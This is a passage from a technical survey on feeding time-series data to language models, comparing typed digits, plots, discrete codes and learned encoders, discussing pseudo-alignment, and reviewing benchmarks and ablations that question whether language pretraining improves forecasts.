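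A line plot also mixes the shape of a series with its scale. In *Twice Upon a Time*, Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026) added a second picture that shows only the shape. They cut the series into overlapping windows, use each window as one column of an image, and rescale all values to between 0 and 1. Doubling every reading, or adding 100 to each, leaves this picture unchanged. A model based on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained with both pictures scored 53.2% on TSRBench, compared with 45.2% for one trained in the same way on line plots alone. It improved on reasoning, prediction and decision-making, but hardly at all on simple perception. Some of the gain may come from the extra encoder that processes the second picture.

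### A test on real alerts

Si and colleagues also compared digits and plots on about 100 real alerts from computer systems. The model received a series and a written procedure and had to decide, for example, whether to raise the alert's priority. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in three scenarios, first with digits and then with plots.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
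|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.3 → 83.3 | 41.6 → 64.5 | 17.8 → 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 62.5 | 17.3 → 48.7 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 38.9 → 66.7 | 30.8 → 70.0 | 0.0 → 49.3 |

Plots scored higher than digits in every comparison, by up to 59.5 points. But each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and eight of the nine scores for digits are below that. Scores of 17% or 0% suggest that many responses contained no valid answer, and Si and colleagues confirm this for GLM-4V-Plus, which produced gibberish in the third scenario. The test is good evidence that plots were more practical for long series with these models, but weaker evidence of how well the models interpret digits when they finish an answer.

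### Discrete codes

The third method gives the model new vocabulary entries for numerical values. It relies on quantisation, which replaces each reading with a code for the interval, or bin, that contains it. Four bins between −1 and 1 could look like this:

| Code | Readings | Value after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to −0.5 | −0.75 |
| B | −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 |

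The readings 0.05, 0.45 and 0.55 become C, C and D. The first two get the same code despite being 0.4 apart, while the last two are 0.1 apart and get different codes. A decoded value can be wrong by up to half a bin, which is 0.25 here and would be 0.0005 with 2,000 bins. *Chat-TS* (2025) describes a tokeniser of this kind, which needs no training and reconstructs series almost perfectly.

Developers usually rescale a series to fit the range of the bins before quantising it, which removes the original scale. A trace that peaks at 2 millivolts and one with the same shape that peaks at 1 millivolt then get identical codes, and the model cannot distinguish them unless it receives the scale separately.

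*ChatTime* (2024) treats time series as a foreign language. It rescales the readings, rounds them to a fixed precision and puts marker characters around each one. Each marked number, such as "###0.2835###", is a single entry in the extended vocabulary, whereas LLMTime would spread the same reading over several tokens. ChatTime can also output these "foreign words", and a decoder turns them back into readings on the original scale.

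With one code per reading, the heart trace still needs 12,000 tokens. Other methods assign codes to whole patches of readings. The tokeniser in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Time Series Analysis using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents 64 readings with four tokens, one of which records their scale. This would shorten the heart trace to fewer than 800 tokens.

*TEMPO* uses finite scalar quantisation, in which a network describes part of a signal with a few numbers and rounds each of them to one of a few levels. Three numbers with eight levels each would give 8³, or 512, possible codes. TEMPO's tokeniser is a transformer, so the code for one part of the signal can depend on the rest. The language model keeps its architecture, and fewer than 1% of the parameters need training. With a language model of 4 billion parameters, TEMPO matched or beat typed digits and cross-attention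 on five benchmarks, including sleep staging and the diagnosis of faulty bearings. Such codes compress the signal, so they may not preserve the exact value of a single reading.

### What a new code still has to learn

A new code gets a row in the embedding table, like a word. But the row for "dog" reflects what the model learned about dogs from text, while the row for a new code usually starts as random numbers. At first, the vector for 0.50 is no more similar to the vector for 0.51 than to the one for −0.90. A shared vocabulary doesn't remove the gap between series and text by itself, because training still has to give each code a meaning.

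In *Continuity and Ordinality Matter*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the codes' starting vectors matter. They trained models on questions about trends, seasonality, volatility and outliers. Some models started with random vectors and others with vectors arranged in numerical order, for instance along a smooth arc (the Slerp method). They then shuffled the ordered vectors among the codes and trained the models again.

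| Starting vectors | Accuracy in order | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-Main | 91.2% | 50.7% |
| Slerp | 89.5% | 49.3% |
| Random | 50.0% | – |

Shuffling changes only which vector stands for which value, so the vectors' mean, covariance and lengths stay the same. Performance still dropped by about 40 points.

Random vectors lowered accuracy more on questions about volatility than on questions about trends. They reached 41.8% on volatility, compared with 98.5% for the best ordered vectors, and 76.8% on trends, compared with 98.8%. Longer training could probably close some of this difference. Li and colleagues point out that ChatTime's codes became partly ordered during training, although nothing in the method required it.

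Codes also don't guarantee better answers than digits. After instruction tuning on Jing and colleagues' questions, ChatTime scored 55.2%, 30 points below Llama-3.1-8B with digits. When asked to put shuffled pieces of a series back in order, ChatTime was right 4.6% of the time and Llama 67.7%. The two also differ in their underlying language model and earlier training, so the codes may not be the main reason for ChatTime's lower scores.

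### Prompting compared with probing

All these results depend on models' answers. Schumacher and colleagues asked whether models extract more from a series than their answers show. They used six classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising physical activities, detecting whale calls and telling healthy muscles from diseased ones. Three vision-language models received each series as spaced digits, as a picture (usually a line plot), or as both.

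The researchers tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the class. In the second, they trained a linear probe to predict the class from the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the average F1 score (from 0 to 1) when the models received both digits and pictures.

| Model | Prompting | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
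| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.150 | 0.611 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.261 | 0.649 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.242 | 0.672 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision, random weights | – | 0.583 |
| Guessing each class equally often | 0.296 | – |

All three models answered worse than random guessing, while the probes came close to specialised time-series models, the best of which scored 0.791. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the apparent weakness of language models comes mainly from prompting, because their internal vectors contain enough information to tell the classes apart.

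However, an untrained Llama model with random weights still gave the probe enough to score 0.583, about nine tenths of the way from random guessing to the trained Llama's score. This is possible because a network with random weights still turns different inputs into different vectors, and the probe can learn from labelled examples which differences matter. On the muscle recordings, two of the trained models allowed perfect classification, and the random one reached 0.933.

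Pretraining brought no measurable benefit for digits but a large one for pictures, where the model can use what it has learned about lines and shapes. With digits alone, the probe scored 0.547 on the trained Llama and 0.572 on the random one. With pictures alone, it scored 0.678 on the trained model and 0.172 on the random one. Mistral and Qwen had a larger lead over the control, but the researchers tested no random versions of these models and used only one set of random weights for Llama.

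Prompting and probing also aren't equally hard tests, because the probe learned from 70 to 34,779 labelled examples per dataset and the prompted models had none. Adding two examples of each class to the prompt slightly lowered the models' scores, but this was still far fewer than the probe had. Across ten prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the best and worst scores differed by 0.088 on average.

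The study shows that the models retain information about the class but make little use of it in their answers. It doesn't show that they understand time series, because a random network passes the same test when the series is given as digits. Schumacher and colleagues warn that the probes may rely on simple cues such as the range of the readings, a steady trend or a repeating pattern. The results with pictures are better evidence that the models have learned something useful, but recognising a shape is different from reasoning about what caused it.

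### Right answers without the series

Correct answers don't prove understanding either. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested four specialised systems on the same questions with the series intact, with it removed, and with its readings shuffled. The table shows their accuracy on questions about patterns, scored against the original answers.

| System | Input | Original series | No series | Shuffled readings |
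|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | Digits | 60.5% | 52.8% | 47.7% |
| Time-MQA | Digits | 55.1% | 44.0% | 51.9% |
| TimeOmni-VL | Images | 58.4% | 58.9% | 50.4% |
| ChatTS | Signal encoder | 59.9% | 59.2% | 48.2% |

TimeOmni-VL and ChatTS did about as well without the series as with it, so they must have got many answers from the wording of the questions and options. They didn't ignore the series entirely, since removing it changed 48% of TimeOmni-VL's answers and 31% of ChatTS's, with gains and losses roughly cancelling out, and shuffling the readings lowered both scores. This reliance on wording therefore occurs with pictures and signal encoders as well as with digits. Two formats can also score equally well on a benchmark when neither adds much to what a model can infer from the question.

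### Digits and plots on the same questions

In TSRBench, a broad comparison of formats on commercial models, Yu and colleagues asked models from 2025 the same questions with the series given as digits, as plots and as both.

| Model | Digits | Plots | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 47.7% | 46.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.6% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 52.4% | 55.6% |

On average, plots do not have the large advantage here that they had in Si and colleagues' test, but the results differ by task. GPT-5 recognised patterns better from plots (83.6% compared with 75.7%) and did better with digits on questions that required calculation (72.2% compared with 64.0%), as one would expect if plots preserve shape and digits preserve exact values.

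Models often answered different questions correctly with each format, so combining the two well should have improved accuracy a lot, but no model gained much from having both. More reasoning helped more than a change of format. With both inputs, a higher reasoning setting raised o4-mini's accuracy by 4.3 points and GPT-5-mini's by 7.2.

The best format can also depend on the model. In *Holtercare-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models analyze long heart recordings, some models did better with video of the trace and others with the readings as text.

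### Models that run code on the data

A model that can run code can analyze a series without taking in every value. For example, it can load 12,000 readings into a program, compute the heart rate and read a single number. This avoids both the many tokens that digits require and the limited resolution of plots, but the model has to select the right computation.

*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared this approach with typed digits on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using two open models. In one condition the models could only run Python code on the data, and in another they could also see the digits.

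| Model and benchmark | Digits | Code | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, TimeSeriesExam | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, TSFU | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |
| qwen3-next-80b, TimeSeriesExam | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |

Models did best in every case when they had both digits and code. Code alone helped gpt-oss-120b but not qwen3-next-80b, which was weaker at programming. Part of the benefit comes from shorter reasoning. On TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b hit its token limit on 26.8% of the questions with only digits and 4.2% with only code. With a higher limit, digits alone might have come closer.

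Rechtorík and colleagues also used a language model to classify the errors. With digits alone, models failed mostly because they had no workable strategy. With code, they tended to choose a suitable statistical test but misinterpret the result. Seeing the readings may help them catch such mistakes, which would explain why the combination worked best.

Code is most useful when a short calculation can answer the question. *TimeThink* (2026) compares a specialised model that has a signal encoder with a general 32-billion-parameter model that can run Python. The model with Python scored 83.7 against the specialised model's 72.8 on the simplest artificial questions, but 25.8 against 35.5 on SenTSR-Bench, which uses real data.

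Neither TSRBench nor Rechtorík and colleagues' study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which are much better at programming. *TQTS-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on a related skill, writing queries that retrieve information from time-series databases. Claude Opus 5 got 49.0% of the queries right and GPT-6 Sol 46.4%, while people scored 87.3% on a random tenth of the questions. The databases use several query languages, so some errors may come from unfamiliar syntax rather than a poor grasp of the data.

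## Time-series encoders and pseudo-alignment

Digits, plots and codes represent a series in a format that a language model can already read or look up in a table. An encoder instead turns the readings into continuous vectors, as vision-language models do with images. This shortens the input for long recordings without rounding the readings to a fixed set of values. But the vectors are new to the language model, so training has to connect them with words.

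### From readings to vectors

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ChatTS*, built a model that answers questions about one or more series. It prepares its input in five steps:

1. It normalises each series so that the values run from 0 to 1.
2. It cuts the series into patches of equal length.
3. A five-layer network encodes each patch as a vector.
4. The last layer of this network gives the vector the same width as a word embedding.
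5. The vectors join the prompt at the point where the question mentions the series.

Normalisation removes the original scale, as does the rescaling that precedes quantisation. ChatTS therefore writes the offset and scaling factor into the prompt as text, so the model can still answer a question about the maximum load.

With 16 readings per patch, a heart trace of 12,000 readings takes up about 750 positions, compared with 84,000 tokens when written as digits. But the model can no longer point to a single reading. *TimeSense* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the encoder each reading's position in the series along with its value.

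They also argue that a model trained only on written answers tends to neglect the series, because most of the training loss comes from ordinary words. Their model has to reconstruct the series from its final vectors as well, with the added loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{ts}=\lVert\hat{X}-X\rVert^2+\lVert\mathcal{F}(\hat{X})-\mathcal{F}(X)\rVert^2$$

where *X* is the series, *X̂* the reconstruction and *F* the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves. Zhang and colleagues added the second term to capture rapid changes. As written, it can't do this. For a series of *L* readings, the squared length of this transform is always *L* times that of the series itself (Parseval's theorem), so the second term is just *L* times the first. It gives reconstruction more weight but doesn't favour rapid changes over slow ones.

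### Patches as mixtures of word vectors

Some researchers try to make the patch vectors resemble words before the language model receives them. The best-known method is reprogramming, from *Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Time-LLM keeps Llama-7B frozen and trains only the layers that prepare the patches and a final layer that turns the model's output into numerical forecasts rather than text.

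Time-LLM first builds a small set of prototypes, each a learned linear combination of the word embeddings. The patches then attend to them in the usual way. The patches *P* supply the queries, and the prototypes *E′* supply the keys and values:

$$Q=PW_Q,\qquad K=E'W_K,\qquad V=E'W_V$$

A final matrix maps the result to the language model's width. A patch influences the result only through its attention weights, because the original patch vector is not added back. A text prompt before the patches describes the dataset, the task and statistics such as the minimum, maximum and overall trend.

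Jin and colleagues illustrate the idea with prototypes for "short up" and "steady down". Combining the two would represent a patch that rises briefly and then falls steadily. In their view, this describes the patch without leaving the space in which the language model was trained.

A mixture of prototypes can preserve much of the information in a patch. Because the weights sum to 1, two prototypes give only one independent weight, but a thousand give up to 999, far more than a patch of 16 readings needs. The width of the attention heads also limits how much information is preserved. Information is also lost when one prototype dominates. If the first of two prototypes leads by a score of 10 for one patch and 12 for another, its weights are 0.99995 and 0.99999, so the two patches get almost identical representations.

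It is less clear that the mixture stays near the word embeddings. The weights that form a prototype can be negative and of any size. Llama-7B has 32,000 word embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, and these almost certainly span the whole space, so any vector in it can be written as a combination of them. Two learned matrices then transform the prototypes further. AlignVLM has a constraint that Time-LLM lacks, because it builds visual tokens as weighted averages of word embeddings.

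Attending to a prototype near the word "up" doesn't give a patch that meaning. The training loss is the squared error of the forecast, so a rising patch could equally well use a prototype near "steady" or "Tuesday", as long as the final layer can turn the result into the right numbers. The word would matter only if the frozen language model processed a vector near "up" in a way that helps to predict a rise.

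In a case study, Jin and colleagues examined 48 patches and 100 prototypes. The patches used only a few of the prototypes, and ten randomly selected prototypes seemed related to words that describe time series. This is some evidence about the prototypes, but it doesn't show whether patches with rising values were matched to words for rising. Removing the reprogramming step raised the forecasting error by 9.2% on average, but it also removed a trained attention layer, which could have helped without any link to language.

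Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Semantic Alignment for LLM-based Time Series Forecasting*, object that short-term fluctuations change how a patch matches words even when the variable stays the same. Their model separates the stable part of each variable from its fluctuations and aligns whole variables with prototypes. This suits words such as "temperature", which identify a variable, but the match with words such as "rising", which describe its current behaviour, ought to change over time.

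### Matching averages, distributions and meanings

Zheng, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, introduced the term pseudo-alignment for a failure of such methods. The method moves the centre of the time-series vectors to the centre of the word vectors, but the two distributions remain different. The team contrasts this with what reprogramming should achieve, using the inequality

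$$\bigl|E[f(s)]-E[f(t)]\bigr|\le K\,W_1(s,t)$$

Here *f* is the language model, *s* stands for word vectors, *t* stands for converted patches, and *K* limits how much *f* can magnify differences. The Wasserstein distance *W*<sub>1</sub> is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match the other.

For example, the points (1, 1), (5, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 2) have the same mean as (3, 1), (3, 5), (1, 3) and (5, 3), but the *W*<sub>1</sub> distance between the two sets is 1.71.

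A Wasserstein distance of zero wouldn't guarantee a true match. An encoder could put every rising patch on the word "fall" and every falling patch on "rise", much as the cat photo landed on the boat caption after the shift that closed the gap. The inequality doesn't rule this out because it compares average outputs, whereas a true match has to hold for individual pairs, such as a rising series and the sentence that describes it.

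The evidence for pseudo-alignment comes mainly from One-Fits-All, a method that feeds patches to six layers of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) without changing their attention and feed-forward weights. After these layers, the average patch vector looked much like the average word vector, but the patches and words still had different structures on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in Time-LLM and a third method.

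Such maps can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than a measured *W*<sub>1</sub> would be. The standard may also be too strict, since sensor readings have no obvious reason to be distributed like words, and the paper warns that complete alignment may harm performance. The paper's comparisons with randomly initialised models are a better reason to doubt that these methods use the language model's pretrained knowledge.

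*Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) uses matched pairs to test more directly how well series, images and text align in a shared contrastive space. It reports that series and text are the hardest pair to align. Alignment was weaker for heart traces with German reports than for those with English ones, especially in pairs that included text. The two collections come from different sources, so language may not be the only reason. But the result suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how the text is represented, which a better signal encoder wouldn't fix.

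### Dimension and the cone effect

A follow-up paper, *Lifting Manifolds to Mitigate Pseudo-Alignment in LLM4TS* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), investigates the cause of pseudo-alignment. Patches of 16 readings, embedded in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, needed 21 principal components to account for 99% of their variance, while the word tokens needed 712.

The count of 21 for patches is low largely because the patches are short. A linear layer that takes in 16 numbers can spread its outputs over at most 16 directions, however wide the output is. The rest presumably come from something else in the embedding, such as information about position. A longer patch could raise the count without any change in the data, so the count reflects the patch length as much as the properties of time series.

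Zheng and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes the patches easy to distort. The cone effect, which crowds a network's embeddings into a narrow range of directions, then merges the average patch with the average word. The cosine similarity between patches and words was near 0 before they passed through GPT-2 and above 0.9 afterward.

They support this with a theorem. It treats a patch vector as a mean *μ<sub>t</sub>* plus random deviations with variance *σ<sub>t</sub>*² in each of *m* dimensions, and a word vector as a mean *μ<sub>w</sub>* plus deviations with variance *σ<sub>w</sub>*² in *n* dimensions. The published formula omits several squares. With these restored, the expected similarity is

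$$E[\cos(x_t,x_w)]\approx\frac{\mu_t\cdot\mu_w}{\sqrt{\bigl(\lVert\mu_t\rVert^2+m\sigma_t^2\bigr)\bigl(\lVert\mu_w\rVert^2+n\sigma_w^2\bigr)}}$$

Suppose both means have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9, and both variances are 0.01. With *n* = 712, the expected similarity is 0.29 for patches with 21 dimensions and 0.18 for patches with 224, so raising the dimension should lower the similarity.

The formula gives dimension a smaller role than the paper does. Even patches with no variation would reach only 0.32 in this example, because the spread of the word vectors keeps the similarity low. A value above 0.9 requires both sets to vary little compared with the lengths of their means, which the cone effect could produce on its own, whatever the dimension of the patches. Dimension also enters the formula only through the total variance *mσ<sub>t</sub>*², so spreading the same variance over 224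 dimensions instead of 21 would leave the similarity at 0.29. The proof also relies on an approximation for large *m*, while the theorem concerns *m* approaching 0.

The theorem also averages over random pairs of patches and words, which hides correct matches, as averaging did with visual tokens. It can explain why the averages merge, but it can't show whether the patches and words share any meaning.

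### TimeSUP

As a remedy, the follow-up, TimeSUP, raises the dimension of the patches by mixing words into them. For each patch, attention selects the most relevant of 1,000 word prototypes. A small network then combines all the patches and their selected prototypes into a fixed number of vectors, such as 8 or 16, and a second network mixes the features within each vector. This raised the number of principal components from 21 to 224.

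Zheng and colleagues say that TimeSUP keeps patches and words distinct while their similarity stays high, but in GPT-2's last layer the similarity was about 0.66 with TimeSUP, compared with more than 0.9 without it. The direction of this change fits the corrected formula. Whether 0.66 counts as high depends on what one expects from a good match.

Adding TimeSUP to five forecasting methods lowered the average squared error of all five by 0.5% to 5% on a dataset of electrical transformer temperatures. On illness data, it helped four of the five. Time-LLM's error there fell from 2.056 to 1.848, but the team's earlier paper reported 1.857 for Time-LLM alone. The two baseline results differ by almost as much as the gain, which makes the gain hard to interpret.

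The experiments also don't establish that the higher dimension caused the gains, because TimeSUP adds trainable layers and shortens the sequence too. Mixing in random vectors instead of word prototypes would also raise the dimension, and would show whether the words contribute anything. Another result complicates the claim that pseudo-alignment causes poor forecasts. Giving GPT-2's attention or normalisation layers random weights clearly separated patches from words but made the forecasts worse.

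### Training on descriptions of series

ChatTS aligns time series with text through training instead of a special alignment layer. Xie and colleagues trained the encoder and Qwen2.5-14B together on artificial series with written questions and answers about them. If a series rises and the correct answer is "an upward trend", the training loss connects that series with those words, which a forecasting loss never does.

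On 525 questions about real series, ChatTS had an F1 score of 0.889 for identifying features such as trends and correlations. GPT-4o scored 0.609 when given the series as plots and 0.542 when given them as digits. On questions with numerical answers, ChatTS had a relative accuracy of 0.788, where 1 means no error, and GPT-4o reached 0.436 with plots. However, GPT-4o had no special training for these tasks.

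A fairer comparison used the same language model and training data as ChatTS, but with the series written as digits. This version did much worse overall and could answer almost no questions about several series at once. It was better at some things, including describing noise, perhaps because an encoder can smooth out small fluctuations that digits preserve. A 32-billion-parameter text model trained the same way still didn't beat the 14-billion-parameter ChatTS.

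Other teams' results are less favourable to ChatTS. Chen and colleagues found that it answered questions about patterns almost as well without the series, so training on descriptions doesn't ensure that a model uses the signal. In tests of TSAlign, a model trained with ChatTS's method also did worse than the same language model trained on digits.

### A correction that keeps the patch

TSAlign, from Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Understanding*, combines an encoder with word vectors but does not replace the patches. It first reduces the word embeddings to a small set of principal directions *D̂*. For the encoded patches *H* of each variable, it computes

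$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{H\hat{D}^\top}{\sqrt{C}}\right),\qquad Z=A\hat{D}$$

$$g=\sigma(Hw_g),\qquad \tilde{H}=H+g\odot Z$$

where *C* is the width of the vectors. *Z* is a mixture of word directions, as in Time-LLM. The gate *g*, a learned number between 0 and 1 for each patch, decides how much of the mixture to add to the original patch vector.

Adding the mixture of word directions to a patch vector is safer than replacing the vector with the mixture. For example, if two patches are at (1, 0) and (5, 0) and the word directions are (0, 1) and (0, −1), both patches have a dot product of 0 with both directions. Softmax therefore gives each direction a weight of 0.5, and the mixture is (0, 0) for both patches. Replacement would make the patches identical, while addition would leave them unchanged.

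Qiu and colleagues compared several ways of aligning the patches, all with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on their own benchmark, TSCognition, and on a set of classification tasks.

| Alignment | Questions | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Linear | 60.9 | 51.8 |
| Matching to prototypes | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| Attention, replacing the patch | 69.3 | 55.2 |
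| Attention, added to the patch | 81.2 | 59.7 |
| Added with a gate (TSAlign) | 85.1 | 64.6 |

Keeping the original patch raised accuracy on the questions by 11.9 points, and adding the gate raised it by another 3.9. This is the clearest evidence that forcing patches into mixtures of word vectors discards useful information.

The contribution of the words themselves is less clear. As with PORTAL, the connector computed without captions, the principal directions need not carry any particular meaning, so nothing in the equations links a rising patch with "up". Joint training on questions and answers would have to create any such link. Replacing the principal directions with random ones would show whether language matters or whether an added attention layer is enough.

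The team also measured the distance between the series and language vectors after alignment, using each set's mean and covariance. TSAlign had the smallest distance. This test is stricter than comparing means alone, but it can miss a complete mismatch in meaning, as with the rising patches that landed on "fall".

### TSAlign's results on TSCognition

TSCognition has 41,086 multiple-choice questions built from 15 public sources. Each question comes with a written context and three to six related series of 437 to 1,059 readings. The five tasks are decoding (recognising patterns), grounding (relating them to the context), inferring (finding dependencies), extrapolating (judging what comes next) and acting (making a decision). The table shows accuracy on questions from the same distribution as the training data. All the models except GPT-5.1 were built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and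 trained on TSCognition.

| Model | Decoding | Grounding | Inferring | Extrapolating | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 22.1 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.1, untrained on the benchmark | 71.4 | 74.6 | 68.3 | 57.4 | 71.5 |
| Digits | 51.7 | 44.0 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 41.5 |
| Plots | 48.5 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 38.1 | 38.2 |
| Time-LLM | 36.0 | 32.5 | 34.1 | 35.4 | 31.6 |
| ChatTS | 39.1 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 28.5 |
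| TSAlign | 83.1 | 85.4 | 91.7 | 77.9 | 90.4 |

TSAlign's lead over GPT-5.1 is partly an effect of training on 32,869 questions of the same kind. The comparison with the other trained models is fairer, and TSAlign's lead over them is very large. Time-LLM and ChatTS did worse than digit input on every task, so using an encoder does not guarantee better results. However, Time-LLM was designed for forecasting and ChatTS depends on its own large training set, so neither was tested in the setting that suits it best.

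TSAlign also saves computation. It needed 16.8 times fewer tokens than digits and 3.0 times fewer than plots, and answered 12.3 and 2.2 times faster. Part of the saving comes from merging the variables. After alignment, TSAlign takes a weighted average of all variables at each patch position:

$$H_{\mathrm{final},i}=\frac{\sum_d g^{(d)}\tilde{H}^{(d)}_i}{\sum_d g^{(d)}}$$

Here *g*<sup>(*d*)</sup> is a second gate, which sets the weight of variable *d*. Six variables therefore take up no more positions than one.

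The equations use the same encoder and gate parameters for every variable, so exchanging the readings of two variables doesn't change this average. The resulting vectors alone therefore can't show whether processor load rose while memory use fell, or the reverse. ChatTS avoids this by inserting each series next to its own name. Yet TSAlign got 91.7% right on the inferring questions, which are about dependencies. Either the implementation adds information that the equations leave out, or many of the questions can be answered without knowing which variable is which.

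On four of the five tasks, TSAlign scored higher on questions from outside the training distribution than it did in the table, reaching 95.3% on acting. These questions may be easier. Removing the series, as Chen and colleagues did with other systems, would show how many questions TSAlign can answer correctly from the wording alone.

The classification tasks are a useful check because they have class labels instead of written questions. TSAlign averaged 64.6% over six datasets, compared with 53.3% for TimesNet, the best specialised time-series model.

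### One vector per reading

*Beyond Tokenization* drops patches, and its model, CADE, turns each reading into its own vector. A linear layer expands the reading into 384 numbers, and a small network maps these to the embedding width of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. This preserves the exact position of each reading but saves less space than patches do.

For classification questions, CADE adds a contrastive loss that pulls the average of a series' vectors towards the embedding of the correct class name and away from those of the other classes. The class-name embeddings stay fixed. Unlike matching the overall means of the series and text embeddings, this ties particular series to particular words, though only through each series' average vector.

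The table compares four versions on about 400 questions per task, with results as percentages. The first version reads digits, and the second uses a linear layer whose random weights stay fixed during training.

| Task | Digits | Random layer | CADE without contrastive loss | CADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 59.8 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| Classification | 68.0 | 78.5 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
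| True or false | 67.8 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| Multiple choice | 47.1 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| Forecasts of the right length | 46.0 | 55.4 | 59.6 | 59.8 |

The random layer achieved most of the gain over digits and the best classification result. The paper concludes that the improvement comes from using continuous vectors, not from learning a good encoder. The claim about continuous vectors is well supported for a model this small. The claim about the encoder follows from the design, because a linear layer only multiplies the reading by fixed numbers and adds others, and the trained network behind it can undo or reshape the result as needed. A random first layer therefore doesn't limit what CADE can learn.

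The contrastive loss improved classification, where it was applied directly, by only 0.5 points, or two questions out of 400. Anomaly detection improved by 11 questions, although the loss was not used there. The paper takes this as a sign of better alignment in general, but the differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them.

Models that read digits did better on several measures. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no training on these tasks, produced forecasts of the requested length 98.4% of the time, compared with 59.8% for CADE. When filling in missing values, the rates were 91.0% and 78.5%. It also scored higher on multiple-choice questions (58.5% against 53.2%), which depend more on general knowledge. DeepSeek is a far larger model, so its lead doesn't show that digits are the better format.

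The small model trained on digits is a closer comparison. On the questions where nearly all the models gave an answer of the right length, its average squared error was 30,757 for forecasts and 5,318 for missing values, slightly lower than CADE's 32,268 and 5,999. These averages cover only 79 forecasting and 148 missing-value questions, probably among the easiest, and series with large values dominate them. CADE also received the readings as digits in both tasks, so its vectors only supplemented the digits.

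## Whether language pretraining improves time-series forecasts

ChatTS and TSAlign need a language model to read questions. A forecaster such as Time-LLM outputs only numbers, so its language model is worth the computation only if it makes those numbers more accurate.

Researchers use ablations to test whether language pretraining improves time-series forecasts. They remove or change the language model, retrain the forecaster and check whether its errors grow. The meaning of a larger error depends on what they removed or changed.

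| Change to the language model | What a larger error would show |
|---|---|
| Remove it | Some property of it helps, which could be its size, its architecture or its pretraining |
| Replace it with a small layer trained from scratch | The forecaster needs more than a small layer can provide |
| Give it random weights and train them | What the model learned from text helps, beyond its architecture |
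| Give it random weights and freeze them | The pretrained weights are better than an arbitrary fixed transformation |

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error (MSE) over *D* predicted values:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(c_i-\hat{c}_i)^2$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the true value and *ĉ<sub>i</sub>* the forecast. Squaring makes large errors count for more. Errors of 1 and 3 give an MSE of 5, while two errors of 2 give an MSE of 4. The mean absolute error (MAE), which leaves out the squaring, is 2 in both cases.

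### Removing the language model

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) began the case against language models in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* They tested Time-LLM, One-Fits-All and CALF, which adapts GPT-2 with LoRA and turns each variable's whole history into one token. In three separate ablations of each method, they passed the encoded series straight to the output layer, replaced the language model with one attention layer, and replaced it with one transformer block. Thirteen datasets and two error measures gave 26 comparisons per method.

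| Method | Parameters, original | Parameters, model removed | Best of three ablations wins | Plain removal wins | Original beats plain removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 6,652 million | 0.55 million | 26 | 16 | 9 |
| CALF | 180 million | 8 million | 22 | 18 | 7 |
| One-Fits-All | 91 million | 9 million | 19 | 13 | 11 |

The paper's headline counts overstate the ablations' advantage because they use the best of three ablations, which gives three chances to beat the original. If all four versions were equally good, the best ablation would win about 19 or 20 of 26 comparisons by chance, which is how many it won against One-Fits-All. The ablation that only removes the language model is a fairer comparison. It won more often than it lost for all three methods, but not by much for One-Fits-All.

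If a forecaster is only as accurate with a language model as without one, the language model isn't worth the extra training time. Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather dataset, while its ablations took about two minutes.

A weakness of Tan and colleagues' study is that they could not fully reproduce Time-LLM's published accuracy. The original Time-LLM paper reports errors for eight of the datasets, and on six of them its MSE is lower than the best ablation's. But Zheng and colleagues also got worse results than published when they ran Time-LLM, so the original figures may depend on conditions that are hard to recreate.

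To separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, Tan and colleagues also ran CALF with four versions of GPT-2 on eight datasets. The version with random starting weights, trained on the series, had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the original pretrained version in 3. When only these two are compared, the random version did better in 9 and the pretrained version in 7. Training could also change all the weights in the random version, but only small LoRA matrices in the pretrained one. The test therefore shows neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm from pretraining.

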